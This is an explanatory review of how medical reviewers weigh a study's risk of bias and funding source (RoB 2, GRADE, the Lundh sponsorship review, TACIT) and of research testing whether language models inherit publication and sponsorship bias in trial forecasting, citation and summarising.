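# Can language models weigh evidence by its provenance and risk of bias?

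## What are provenance and risk of bias, and how do human reviewers weigh them?

Provenance and risk of bias both help a reader decide how far to trust a study. A study's provenance is where it comes from: who paid for it, who did it, where it was published, and whether it was registered, corrected or retracted. Its risk of bias is the chance that flaws in its design, conduct or reporting push its result away from the truth. Medicine has the most developed methods for judging both, largely because doctors and health agencies must act on studies they did not run, many of them paid for by companies with a product to sell. People now use language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to read and summarise the same literature, and researchers who test the models mostly compare them against the methods that human reviewers developed.

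### Trials, reviews and how a literature becomes skewed

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to treatments by chance, so older patients, sicker patients and patients who differ in unmeasured ways tend to be spread evenly across the groups. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of the handbook of the review organisation Cochrane, explains that each group therefore has the same prognosis, on average, before treatment starts. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the treatment is the likely cause. *RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019) defines bias as a systematic deviation from the effect that a large randomised trial without flaws would show.

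One trial rarely settles a question, so researchers conduct systematic reviews, in which they search for all the studies on a question by a stated method and appraise each one. If the studies are similar enough, they often pool the results in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which more precise studies count for more. Any flaws in the individual studies carry over into the pooled estimate. The estimate is also less reliable if the studies the reviewers found are not a fair sample of those conducted.

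Publication bias arises when a study's result affects whether it is published. Researchers are more likely to write up a drug's success than its failure, and journals are more likely to accept it. Selective reporting happens within a published study, as when researchers measure pain on several scales at several times and report only the comparison that came out best. Sponsorship bias is the tendency of studies to favour their funders' interests, and it can enter at any stage from choosing the question to deciding whether to publish. Spin is wording that makes a result look better than the data allow, as when an abstract dwells on a promising subgroup after the main comparison has failed.

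The trials of gabapentin, a drug that its maker tested against nerve pain, combine several of these. Lisa Bero, who studies bias in research at the University of Colorado, described them in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Of 19 industry-sponsored trials, seven were never published. Researchers found that four of the papers reported only selected outcomes and 11 reported only selected analyses. In some cases, a statistically significant outcome had replaced the planned primary outcome. Bero pointed out that a reader can hardly detect this from the paper. Someone has to compare the paper with the protocol, or with internal company documents of the kind that lawsuits reveal.

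A sponsor can also bias a body of research without distorting any single study in it. Bero cited an analysis showing that research funded by Coca-Cola was much more likely to be about exercise than about sugar. Even if every one of those exercise studies were sound, a reader who relied on them to learn what causes weight gain would get a skewed picture.

### Judging one trial with RoB 2

RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool for judging randomised trials, replaced a 2008 version. A reviewer applies it to one numerical result at a time, because the same trial can measure deaths reliably but pain badly. The tool has five domains, each covering one way bias can enter. In each domain, the reviewer answers a few fairly factual "signalling questions" with yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information. A "probably" answer rests on judgement but counts the same as a firm one. An algorithm turns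 the answers into a proposed rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk, which the reviewer can override with a written reason. Trained reviewers using the tool still often disagree.

An invented trial shows how the steps work. A company randomises 200 people with knee pain, 100 to its new tablet and 100 to usual care, with no placebo. It reports that after 12 weeks the tablet group's pain was 1.5 points lower on a ten-point scale. The questions below come from *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2019).

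To assess **randomisation**, the reviewer checks whether the sequence was random, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, and whether the groups differed at the start by more than chance would explain. In this trial, an independent centre generated the sequence by computer and gave out each assignment by telephone after the patient had enrolled, and the two groups were similar at the start, so the reviewer rates the risk of bias as low. If the clinic had kept the list where doctors could see it, they could have steered healthier patients towards the tablet, and the reviewer would rate the risk as high.

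**Deviations from the intended treatment.** Everyone in this trial knew who was taking the tablet, but that alone does not decide the rating. The reviewer also asks whether the trial setting led people to depart from the protocol, for instance whether disappointed patients in the usual-care group sought the new drug elsewhere. Nothing in the report suggests this, so the answer is "probably no". The company also analysed all the patients it could measure according to their randomly assigned group, which is the appropriate analysis here, so the risk of bias is again rated low. Sterne and colleagues expected such ratings to surprise users of the older tool, many of whom had marked trials down simply for being unblinded.

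**Missing data.** At 12 weeks the company has pain scores for 96 people in the usual-care group but only 80 in the tablet group, and several of those who left gave lack of relief as their reason. The rating is "some concerns" if people's pain could have affected who dropped out, and "high" if it probably did. The unequal losses and the reasons people gave both suggest that it probably did, so the rating is high. No percentage of missing patients is safe in itself. Higgins and colleagues give the example of a treatment group of 1,000 people in which researchers followed 900 and counted 18 deaths, a mortality of 2%. If 20 of the missing 100 also died, the true mortality is 3.8%.

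**Outcome measurement.** The patients score their own pain and know what they are taking. That knowledge could affect their scores, though it would hardly affect a count of deaths. The reviewer again has to decide whether it merely could have had an effect or probably did. For a tablet that nobody has strong beliefs about, "some concerns" is a reasonable rating. The guidance gives patient-reported symptoms in homeopathy trials as an example where an effect is likely, so the rating there is "high".

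**Selection of the reported result.** Before the trial began, the company entered its plan in a trial registry, a public database. The entry lists "pain" as the outcome but gives no scale or time point. The reviewer cannot tell whether the company always planned to report the 12-week score or chose it as the best of several, so the reviewer answers "no information" and rates this domain "some concerns". The rating would be "high risk" if the entry had listed a different scale and the company had dropped it because the result was poor.

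The overall rating is at least as bad as the worst domain, so this result is at high risk of bias. If the company had traced the missing patients and found no problems, two domains with some concerns would remain. The reviewer would then have to decide whether together they lower confidence enough to rate the result high risk anyway.

The form omits several things that matter about this trial. It has no question on whether usual care was a fair comparison for the tablet, or whether pain was the right outcome to study. A second trial that failed and was never published would not affect the rating. If the company had also measured stiffness but left it out of the paper, the rating of the pain result would not change either, because Higgins and colleagues have reviewers assess missing outcomes for the review as a whole. The form also has no entry for the funder, and reviewers may not add a domain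 for it.

A RoB 2 judgement depends mostly on a trial's design and conduct, but provenance can also affect it a little, through the researchers' reputation and motives. If a paper gives no details of how the researchers generated the allocation sequence, the reviewer may still answer "probably yes" to whether it was random when an experienced trials unit ran a large trial, or "probably no" when the same investigators clearly used non-random sequences in other trials. Higgins and colleagues also mention a vested interest as one reason researchers might select the result they report.

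### From single trials to a body of evidence

Reviewers use their ratings of single trials in GRADE, a method for rating the certainty of all the evidence on one outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. High certainty means that reviewers are very confident the true effect is close to the estimate. Moderate certainty means that the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. Low certainty means that confidence in the estimate is limited, and very low certainty means that the true effect is likely to be substantially different from the estimate.

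The rating starts from study design. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers watch who gets which treatment without assigning it, normally starts at low, though it can move up, for example when an effect is very large. Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons:

- risk of bias in the studies themselves;
- inconsistency, when the studies disagree by more than chance would explain;
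- indirectness, when the people, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from those in the question;
- imprecision, when there are too few patients or events to pin the effect down;
- publication bias, when reviewers suspect that unfavourable studies are missing.

Suppose there were five trials like the knee tablet trial. The rating of their evidence would start at high and drop to moderate for risk of bias. If all five were small, favourable and funded by the manufacturer, reviewers would have grounds to suspect that unfavourable trials had gone unpublished, and could lower the rating to low. Statistical methods can estimate what missing studies would have shown, but GRADE requires only a judgement that studies are probably missing. Funding can most naturally affect the rating through this judgement about publication bias, because a set of small company-funded trials is one of the patterns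 that raise suspicion.

### How much the sponsor matters

The standard measurement of sponsors' influence is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues published in 2017. They gathered 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other sponsors. Their search ran to 2015, and Cochrane had not replaced the 2017 version by August 2026. The table gives the pooled risk ratios, where a ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in company-sponsored studies.

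| Feature of the study | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Harms results favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
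| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

The first ratio means that if 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 76 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would. The National Academies proceedings mistakenly report this as "about 30 times more likely", when the ratio means 27% more often. The estimate has changed little since an earlier version of the review, which pooled 14 papers and arrived at 1.24, according to AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*. The figure for harms is too imprecise to show anything. The ratio of 0.83 means that the conclusions of company-sponsored studies matched their own data less often than those of independent studies did, which is the closest the review comes to measuring spin.

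Company-sponsored studies were better blinded than the others, and no worse in how they generated and concealed the random sequence, followed up patients or reported outcomes. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the sponsor effect comes from biases that standard risk-of-bias assessment cannot explain.

That conclusion is somewhat uncertain for two reasons. The comparison is observational, and a company that funds only trials it expects to succeed would get favourable results more often even if the trials were unbiased. The assessments also predate RoB 2, and the older Cochrane tool was particularly weak at assessing selective reporting, so a finding of "no difference" on that item is little evidence about whether companies choose which outcomes to report.

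Smaller and newer studies mostly point the same way. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* covers reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, against one of 23 reviews without industry sponsorship, although most reviews in both groups were at high risk of bias (three of four and 20 of 23). With only four industry-sponsored reviews, the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor (92%), against 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). Trials with favourable results are probably cited more often, so neither percentage should be generalised to all trials. A separate Cochrane review, however, found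 no clear difference in how often systematic reviews reached statistically favourable results with and without financially conflicted authors, though that comparison rested on one study of 124 reviews.

A well-run trial can still favour its sponsor. Jonathan Sterne, one of the developers of RoB 2, used the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) as his main example in a 2013 talk, *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*. Its maker, Merck, paid for a large trial called VIGOR, which compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen. Patients on rofecoxib had fewer stomach complications but five times the risk of a heart attack. The investigators, all of whom worked for Merck or had ties to it, interpreted this as a sign that naproxen protects the heart. Without a placebo group, the trial could not show whether naproxen was protective or rofecoxib was harmful. Merck withdrew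 the drug in 2004, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it, and a later meta-analysis found that drugs of its class raise the risk of heart attack. Sterne thought it likely that the sponsor's interests had influenced the choice of comparator. The raised heart attack risk was in the trial's published results, but an appraisal of its randomisation and blinding would not have picked up this warning.

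Appraising a study's design and weighing its provenance are therefore separate tasks, and a reviewer can be good at only one of them. A reviewer could complete every RoB 2 form correctly and still reproduce the bias that sponsors introduced into the literature through their choice of questions, comparators and what to publish. Another could distrust every company trial and never notice that staff could see the allocation list. Likewise, a language model's high score on risk-of-bias forms is no evidence that it considers who funded a study.

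### Should funding count as a bias of its own?

According to *Reporting of conflicts of interest from drug trials in Cochrane reviews*, Cochrane let reviewers include sponsorship in the risk-of-bias assessment in the 2008 edition of its handbook, but told them not to in the 2011 edition.

Bero has argued for a funding item on the grounds that funding fits the definition of bias, because it goes with a systematic shift in results, and that the evidence for this shift is better than the evidence for many things reviewers routinely check. Opponents say reviewers should look for the mechanisms behind the shift, but that works only if reviewers can identify and measure every mechanism and allow for it in the meta-analysis. Bero told Medical Xpress (2017) that there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases". In a comment that appears in *Evaluation of the Cochrane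 tool for assessing risk of bias*, Roseman similarly said that industry involvement may affect results through mechanisms the existing domains do not fully capture.

Sterne argued that company funding is not in itself a reason to dismiss evidence. Companies employ experienced people who follow detailed written procedures, and Sterne saw little evidence that their trials are more often flawed or fraudulent. In Sterne's view, the main problems are unreported outcomes, unreported studies and the choice of comparator, so marking down the published trials misplaces the blame. For the influenza drug Tamiflu, Sterne argued that the bias was in the meta-analysis rather than the published results, because the meta-analysis almost certainly lacked the negative studies. When a company has funded the research, reviewers should therefore search harder for unreported results, look closely at the comparator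 and, where possible, compare all the candidate treatments with one another. When Sterne and colleagues published RoB 2 six years later, they left funding out because they reasoned that it would act indirectly, through the domains already in the tool.

That last argument conflicts with the Lundh review. If funding biased results through the domains, company-funded trials should do worse on them, and they did not. Sterne's earlier argument is stronger because it places most of the problem outside the single trial, where a form for single trials could not find it. A funding domain would also create a practical problem. Under RoB 2 the worst domain sets the overall rating, so a mark against company funding would lower the rating of every company-funded trial, and reviewers could no longer separate the careful ones from the careless. But keeping funding off the form protects readers only if reviewers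 then do the extra searching, which RoB 2 does not require. Some reviews have ignored the rule. *Endoscopic versus surgical treatment for infected necrotizing pancreatitis*, for example, used RoB 2 and also counted funding as a potential risk of bias.

Lundh, Boutron and colleagues, in *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, describe a newer, separate assessment for reviewers to use alongside RoB 2. A reviewer works through guidance questions about the funders and the main academic researchers, then decides whether the trial as a whole raises "notable concern" about conflicts of interest. This judgement does not change the trial's risk-of-bias rating. Reviewers use it to split the trials into two groups, or to repeat the meta-analysis without the trials of concern and see whether the result changes. Cochrane ran a training session on the tool in February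 2026, and its developers had planned to submit the paper describing it early that year.

TACIT also has the reviewer record whether there was enough information to judge, and that may be the harder part. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 articles from leading journals against public records of who had worked with, or taken money from, social media companies. About half the articles had a tie recent enough that the journal's rules called for disclosure, but any tie was disclosed in only a fifth. Among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had one. A human or machine reader who has only the paper will often be unable to weigh its provenance.

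## Do models inherit the publication and sponsorship bias of what they read?

Suppose researchers have run ten trials of a drug, and it worked in five. Journals published the five successes and one of the failures, so a reader would think the drug worked in five trials out of six. A language model could pass on this distortion in three ways. Its training text may include the six published trials but not the other four. If the model searches the web before answering, the search may return only the three best-known papers, all of them favourable. When the model summarises one of those papers, it may repeat its conclusion even where the data do not support it.

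An answer based on the six published trials reproduces the bias of the literature, and an answer based on the three best-known ones makes it worse. Researchers can measure the full error only if they know about all ten trials, because "five out of six" is correct for the published ones.

### Failures missing from the training text

Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that models inherit the positive bias of the papers they learn from. Lee cites an analysis of more than 4,600 papers in which the share reporting positive results passed 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. In psychology, 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, a format in which the journal guarantees publication whatever the outcome. Lee worries that a model trained on such papers would learn that most experiments succeed and then misjudge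 which lines of research are promising.

Lee has proposed a test of this hypothesis but has not run it. Researchers would take 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, and give several models only what was known at the start: the hypothesis, drug, disease, phase and design. Each model would estimate the probability of success, and the researchers would compare the estimates with the outcomes. Lee expects the models to give systematically higher probabilities of success to trials that failed. In a second experiment, the models would also see records of related trials. Lee predicts that records of successes alone would make the forecasts worse than no records.

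A better test for bias is to compare a model's average forecast with the share of all the trials that succeeded. High probabilities for failed trials would not prove bias on their own. If 60 of 100 trials succeed, a forecaster who knows only that rate will give every trial a 60% chance, including the 40 that fail, and will have no bias.

The trials also have to end after the model's training cutoff, or the model can answer from memory. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) tested how well models could tell cancer trials that ran to completion from trials that stopped early. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an AUROC of 0.84 on 675 older trials, meaning it ranked a random completed trial above a random stopped one 84% of the time. On 136 trials whose final status appeared after its training cutoff, its AUROC fell to 0.65, although the newer trials may also have been harder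 to predict.

Even a registry does not include the outcomes of all ten trials in the opening example. Koyun (2026) points out in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* that sponsors post results for only a minority of trials due to report, and that sponsor type is the strongest predictor of whether they do.

### Which way do the forecasts err?

Several researchers have run tests like Lee's, and the errors do not all go in the direction Lee expects. In October 2026, Fezzi asked four models how likely each of the 675 cancer trials was to run to completion. All four were too pessimistic on average. The actual completion rate was 75.4%, but the average forecast was 65.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, 67.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 69.4% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 71.4% for GPT-5.5.

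However, a completed trial can still show that the drug does nothing, and in Fezzi's wider dataset, efficacy or futility was the stated reason for only 15.7% of the stopped trials. The models also recognised many of the trials, and some of what they recalled was too pessimistic. Of the trials that Claude recalled as stopped, 30% had been completed, and for DeepSeek the figure was 53%. These results suggest that the models don't assume all trials go well, but they don't show whether the models expect too much of the drugs.

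Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CT Open*, asked a question closer to Lee's, which was whether the treatment would do significantly better than the comparator. They used automated web searches to exclude any trial with public results before a cutoff date, and a manual check of 50 of the remaining trials found one doubtful case. On trials that first reported after August 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both reached about 74% balanced accuracy on this question. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model gets right. A model that leans towards success can therefore get the same score as one that leans towards failure, so the 74% does not show which way these models leaned.

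In preliminary experiments, Wang and colleagues also found that giving models preclinical evidence, such as animal studies, consistently made their forecasts worse. This could be because the animal literature is too positive, or equally because results in animals have little bearing on whether a particular trial in patients succeeds.

Koyun had models predict the effect size in 655 trials, measured as the difference between two groups in the share of patients who had the outcome. Claude Sonnet 5's 90% intervals contained the reported result only 70% of the time. The model was overconfident, but this is not evidence of optimism, because a result can fall outside an interval on either side. Koyun also repeated the forecasts with the drug's identity hidden. Claude's squared error was 57% lower than that of guessing the average effect when it knew the drug, and 46% lower when it did not. Most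 of its accuracy therefore came from the disease, the outcome and the type of comparison. If exaggerated published results were distorting the forecasts, naming the drug should push them above the real effects, and the same pairs of forecasts could show whether it does.

The clearest sign that language models are optimistic about trials comes from an earlier generation of models. Koyun cites a 2024 comparison by Jin and colleagues in which language models matched HINT, a specialised prediction system, on trials that succeeded but missed negative ones, as Lee's hypothesis predicts.

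A similar pattern appears in psychology. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) summarises work by Cui and colleagues, who had GPT-4 stand in for the participants in published experiments. GPT-4 reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects. The simulated effects were often larger than those in people, and some were significant where the original study had found no significant effect. GPT-4 may have learned from the literature that psychological effects are large and reliable. But if simulated participants vary less than real ones, that alone would enlarge effects measured in standard deviations and turn null results significant.

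In economics, recent models do much better. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans of studies whose results first appeared in 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. The main sample covers 1,459 effects from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was scored on 21 of the papers and had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Regressing results on forecasts gave slopes of 0.86 to 0.90 for the three newest models, so they slightly exaggerated the differences between effects. At a slope of 0.86, when two forecasts differed by 0.10 standard deviations, the results differed by about 0.086 on average. The slope doesn't measure whether the forecasts were too high overall.

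Vivalt could also score the models only on results that researchers had chosen to release. If researchers held back disappointing studies, the models and the reference results could share a bias and so agree closely. Vivalt notes that most of the studies were randomised, which may limit selective reporting within a paper, but this would not correct for studies that nobody wrote up.

In biology, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) reports a result in the opposite direction. The study gave models hypotheses such as "this drug lowers the activity of this gene in this cell line", along with results from related experiments. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave probabilities that were too low on average. But exactly half of the hypotheses were true by design. Most drugs probably do not affect most genes, so a model with realistic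 expectations about biology would also have given probabilities that were too low on this test.

Models might also overestimate the success of trials because their forecasts are too optimistic in general. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models on forecasts about everyday and professional scenarios, and 14 were too optimistic. The other two, both from Anthropic, were too pessimistic. A generally optimistic model would overestimate the success of trials even if its training text had included every failure. To attribute the error to publication bias, researchers would need to show that it is larger for research results than for other forecasts. Lee also suggests checking whether a model's errors are larger in the medical fields where journals leave out more of the failures. Finding this pattern would be much stronger evidence of inheritance than finding optimism on average, but none of these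 forecasting studies provides it.

### Models also read the corrections

Models learn about trials from systematic reviews, critiques, regulators' reports and registry entries as well as from the journal articles that report them, which weakens the case that they inherit publication and sponsorship bias. Lee's figures on publication bias all come from published papers, as does the estimate Lee cites that over 90% of drug candidates that enter clinical trials are never approved. For a model that has learned it, that estimate is a reason for caution about a new drug. Researchers have also written at length about the antidepressant trials that companies left unpublished, so a model may have learned more about those failures than doctors knew when the drugs were new.

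Fezzi found direct evidence that models have learned from the registry. Fezzi showed each model the design of a trial, with the title, registry number and enrolment removed, and asked whether it recognised the trial. Claude Opus 5.5 returned the exact eight-digit registry number, which can't be guessed from a design, for 69% of the 675 trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek for 46% and Gemini for 43%. When the models gave a definite outcome from memory, it matched the registry 72% to 87% of the time.

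This supports the counter-argument only for trials whose results are public. Fezzi included only trials with posted results, and a model can hardly have learned the results of a trial whose sponsor never reported them. Its training data may show that such a trial exists, but the model would have to estimate what the trial found.

A model may also know about a bias and fail to allow for it. In *OptimismBench*, when a scenario stated how often an event happens, every model repeated that figure and the optimism disappeared. It returned when the models had to work out a probability themselves. Similarly, a model might correctly say that most drug candidates fail but still be too optimistic about the drug it is asked about. Stating the failure rate in the question may be an easy way to reduce this error, though *OptimismBench* shows only that models can repeat a stated rate, which is easier than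 combining it with evidence about a particular drug.

### Which papers do models bring up?

A model can add to the bias of the literature if it favours prominent papers and those papers report more favourable results than the rest. To prove that a model does this, researchers would have to compare the results of the papers it cites with the results of all the relevant papers it could have cited. Existing studies mostly measure how much models favour prominent papers.

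*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) tested which references GPT-4o suggests from memory. The researchers gave the model the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of each of 10,000 papers published in highly ranked journals between 1999 and 2021, and asked for as many references as the real paper had. The papers cited 274,951 references in total. GPT-4o suggested almost as many, of which 116,939, or 43%, matched a real publication in a large database.

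About 90% of these real suggestions were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the share among the references the human authors chose. Since a model is more likely to get the details of a famous paper right, excluding suggestions that matched no real paper could by itself have left mostly famous ones. Algaba and colleagues therefore also compared each paper's real suggestions with an equal number of its most-cited human-chosen references, and the suggestions still had more citations.

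The real suggestions more often had funding from the US National Institutes of Health or National Science Foundation, and they received more news coverage. Both funders are public, so this does not indicate a bias towards companies. For clinical questions, however, a preference for highly cited papers could introduce such a bias, because nearly all the industry-funded trials in the most-cited set described earlier favoured their sponsors. Algaba and colleagues found a strong preference for prominent papers, but they did not sort the papers by result, so their study does not show whether models also prefer positive findings.

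The preference looks different in chatbots that search the web, as many now do. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) turned 20 new Cochrane reviews into questions for Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 in July 2026. They asked each chatbot every question four times as a patient, four times as a clinician and four times as a researcher, which gave 720 answers. They told the chatbots to find original studies and leave out reviews, so that the chatbots would not just copy Cochrane's list.

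On average, an answer cited 39.2% of the studies that the Cochrane reviewers had included. GPT-5.5 cited 63.1%, Claude 37.0% and Gemini 17.3%, largely because GPT-5.5 cited about 16 studies per answer and Gemini about four. The share differed less by who was asking, at 42.8% for a researcher and 36.1% for a patient. Together, the 720 answers cited 74.2% of the 442 included studies.

The studies that chatbots cited had a median of 195 participants, against 97 for those they never cited, and more than twice as many citations per year. These features tend to go together, so Liu and colleagues estimated the effect of each while holding the others constant. Each doubling of a study's size went with 50% higher odds that a chatbot would cite it. The association with citations narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), but only 330 studies had complete data, so a moderate preference for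 highly cited papers remains quite possible. Free availability made no clear difference, which is some evidence against the idea that chatbots mostly cite whatever is free to read.

A preference for large trials might even reduce publication bias. Small trials with disappointing results are easier to leave unpublished than large ones, so published small trials tend to make treatments look better than they are. But companies can afford large trials, so a search that favours them could return more sponsored research. Liu and colleagues did not compare the funders or results of the studies that chatbots found and missed, so we can't tell from their data which effect is larger.

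Agreement with Cochrane is also an incomplete test of bias. Cochrane's reviewers search hard for unpublished studies, but they can include only the ones they find. In the opening example, if the reviewers had found only the six published trials, a chatbot that cited all six would score 100% and miss the same four failures.

### Repeating what a paper concludes

In some papers, the conclusions do not match the results. Lundh and colleagues found this mismatch more often in company-sponsored studies. A model that summarizes such a paper by repeating its conclusions will pass on the bias, but one that works from the reported numbers could avoid it.

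To separate the two, researchers could take papers whose conclusions go further than their data and have a model summarise each one twice, once from the full text and once with the conclusions removed. If the second summary is more cautious, the model was relying on the conclusions. Repeating this with company-funded and independent papers would then show whether this reliance favours sponsors. Tests of how models react to spin measure part of this.

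Models can make a related mistake by carrying over a result without checking that it applies. Wang and colleagues gave models the reported results of about 15 completed trials similar to the one whose outcome they had to predict. This helped in some cases. When it turned a correct forecast into a wrong one, the similar trials were usually relevant, but the model had overlooked a difference in design. For instance, the open model Qwen2.5-14B used the results of the MARVEL trial to forecast the MIRACLE trial, although MIRACLE had enrolled exactly the patients that MARVEL had excluded. Taking a result at face value in this way would also pass on any bias in it, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether the mistakes made treatments look better.

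### Do answers on sponsored topics favour the sponsor?

Any of these routes could bias an answer about a drug, a sweetener, alcohol or tobacco towards the industry. The citation, retrieval and forecasting studies above do not isolate this bias. Algaba and colleagues looked at public funders, Liu and colleagues did not analyse funding, and the forecasting results above do not separate errors on company trials from errors on independent ones.

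A model may give favourable answers about a product because the product works, so those answers alone don't show sponsorship bias. To test a search-based system for this bias, researchers could run it twice on the same question, once with all the papers and once without the sponsored ones. They would also need to run it with an equal number of independent papers removed instead, to see whether the answer changes less, since losing any papers might change it. Testing answers from memory would mean training two otherwise identical models, one without the sponsored papers, which is far more expensive.

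Any lean toward a sponsor's view probably grows with the share of the literature the sponsor paid for. Industry sponsored only four of the 27 reviews of sweetened drinks described earlier, so if a model counted them all equally, the independent reviews would outweigh the sponsored ones. A new drug may have few or no independent trials, so equal weighting would largely reproduce the sponsor's view.

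An audit that checks only for false statements would miss some of the influence of sponsorship. A model that learned from Coca-Cola's research on exercise, for instance, could answer a question about weight gain accurately but devote most of the answer to exercise and little to sugar. Auditors would have to compare how much space an answer gives each cause with how much that cause matters.

Auditors would also have to know which papers are sponsored. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that authors often leave industry ties undeclared. If auditors sort papers by declared ties, some sponsored research will end up in the independent group, and the difference between the two groups will look smaller than it is.

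## Do models weigh a study by who funded, wrote or published it?

Readers may trust a trial's result less if they learn that a company paid for it, and more if they see that a famous journal published it. Researchers measure the effect of such labels by changing only the label and keeping the study the same. They tested doctors this way years before they tested language models.

### How doctors react to a company's name

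In 2012, Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 board-certified internists abstracts of invented trials of three invented drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. They varied the trials' rigour (high, medium or low) and stated funder (a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health, or none). Regardless of rigour, the odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high after a company-funded trial as after a publicly funded one (odds ratio 0.52). If 50% of doctors would prescribe a drug after a publicly funded trial, about 34% would after a company-funded one; if 80% would, the figure would fall to about 68%.

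A French experiment found no clear effect of funding disclosure on doctors' confidence in a trial's conclusions. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) disguised the drugs and authors in 75 real abstracts of company-funded trials, all with favourable conclusions. Each of 354 general practitioners read one abstract with no funding information, with the company's name, or with the company's name and the authors' financial ties, then rated their confidence in the conclusions from 0 to 10. Compared with no information, naming the company changed the average rating by +0.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 1.0), and naming both the company and the ties changed it by −0.4 (−1.3 to 0.4). The researchers had planned the experiment to detect only a large difference, so a one-point drop after full disclosure remains possible.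 Each doctor also saw only one abstract, with no other funder to compare it with, and may have paid little attention to the funding line.

Dutch psychiatrists reacted to a study's result but not to its funder. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019), 395 psychiatrists read an abstract about a fictitious antipsychotic, with either a favourable or an unfavourable result and with or without company funding. Average credibility, on a ten-point scale, was 4.64 with company funding and 4.76 without, a difference well within chance. Favourable results scored 4.29 and unfavourable ones 5.10. Yet when asked afterwards, the same psychiatrists strongly agreed that a drug company can influence study results, with an average of 8.0 out of 10.

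### How large should the discount be?

A company wants its drug to look good, so its funding is a reason to doubt a favourable result. It is a much weaker reason to doubt an unfavourable one, which the company had no motive to produce. How much to discount a study should therefore depend on both its funder and the direction of its result. Tijdink and colleagues tested for this interaction and found no sign of it (p = 0.99).

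Published differences between company and independent trials give a rough idea of how much bias could contribute to favourable results. In the Lundh review, company studies favoured the sponsor's product 27% more often. Even if bias produced the whole difference, it would account for only about a fifth of the favourable company results. *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials* (Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues, 2024) found a wider gap among 1,532 trials from three leading medical journals. The main result was favourable in 82% of company-funded trials and 54% of the others, so on the same assumption bias would account for about a third. The internists' drop from 50% to 34% in the example above is also about a third, which puts their reaction at the top of this range.

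Some of the difference probably has other causes. Companies choose trials that are likely to succeed and, as Hughes and colleagues point out, may also compare a drug with a placebo when an effective drug exists. The right average discount is therefore probably more than zero but less than a third. As in the Lundh review, weaker blinding cannot explain the gap, because the company-funded trials were more often double-blind. Companies also posted results in the US trial registry more often (78% against 41%).

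Hughes and colleagues nevertheless recommend judging a trial by its rigour, not its funder. Their sample gives this advice weak support because it contained only published trials, so it could not show whether companies had withheld failed ones. The advice works better as a rule about when to reduce the discount for company funding. If a paper matches a detailed plan registered in advance, readers have less reason to worry about who paid for the trial.

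### What happens when researchers change the author?

As of December 2026, no good experiment appears to have changed only a study's funder or conflict-of-interest statement and measured how a language model's judgement changes. Such an experiment would be easier to run on models than on doctors, because a model without stored memory can judge the same abstract afresh under every label, while a doctor would recognise it the second time. Researchers could reuse the 75 French abstracts and add trials with unfavourable results. A model that discounts company trials justifiably would lower its confidence in those with favourable results and change little on the others.

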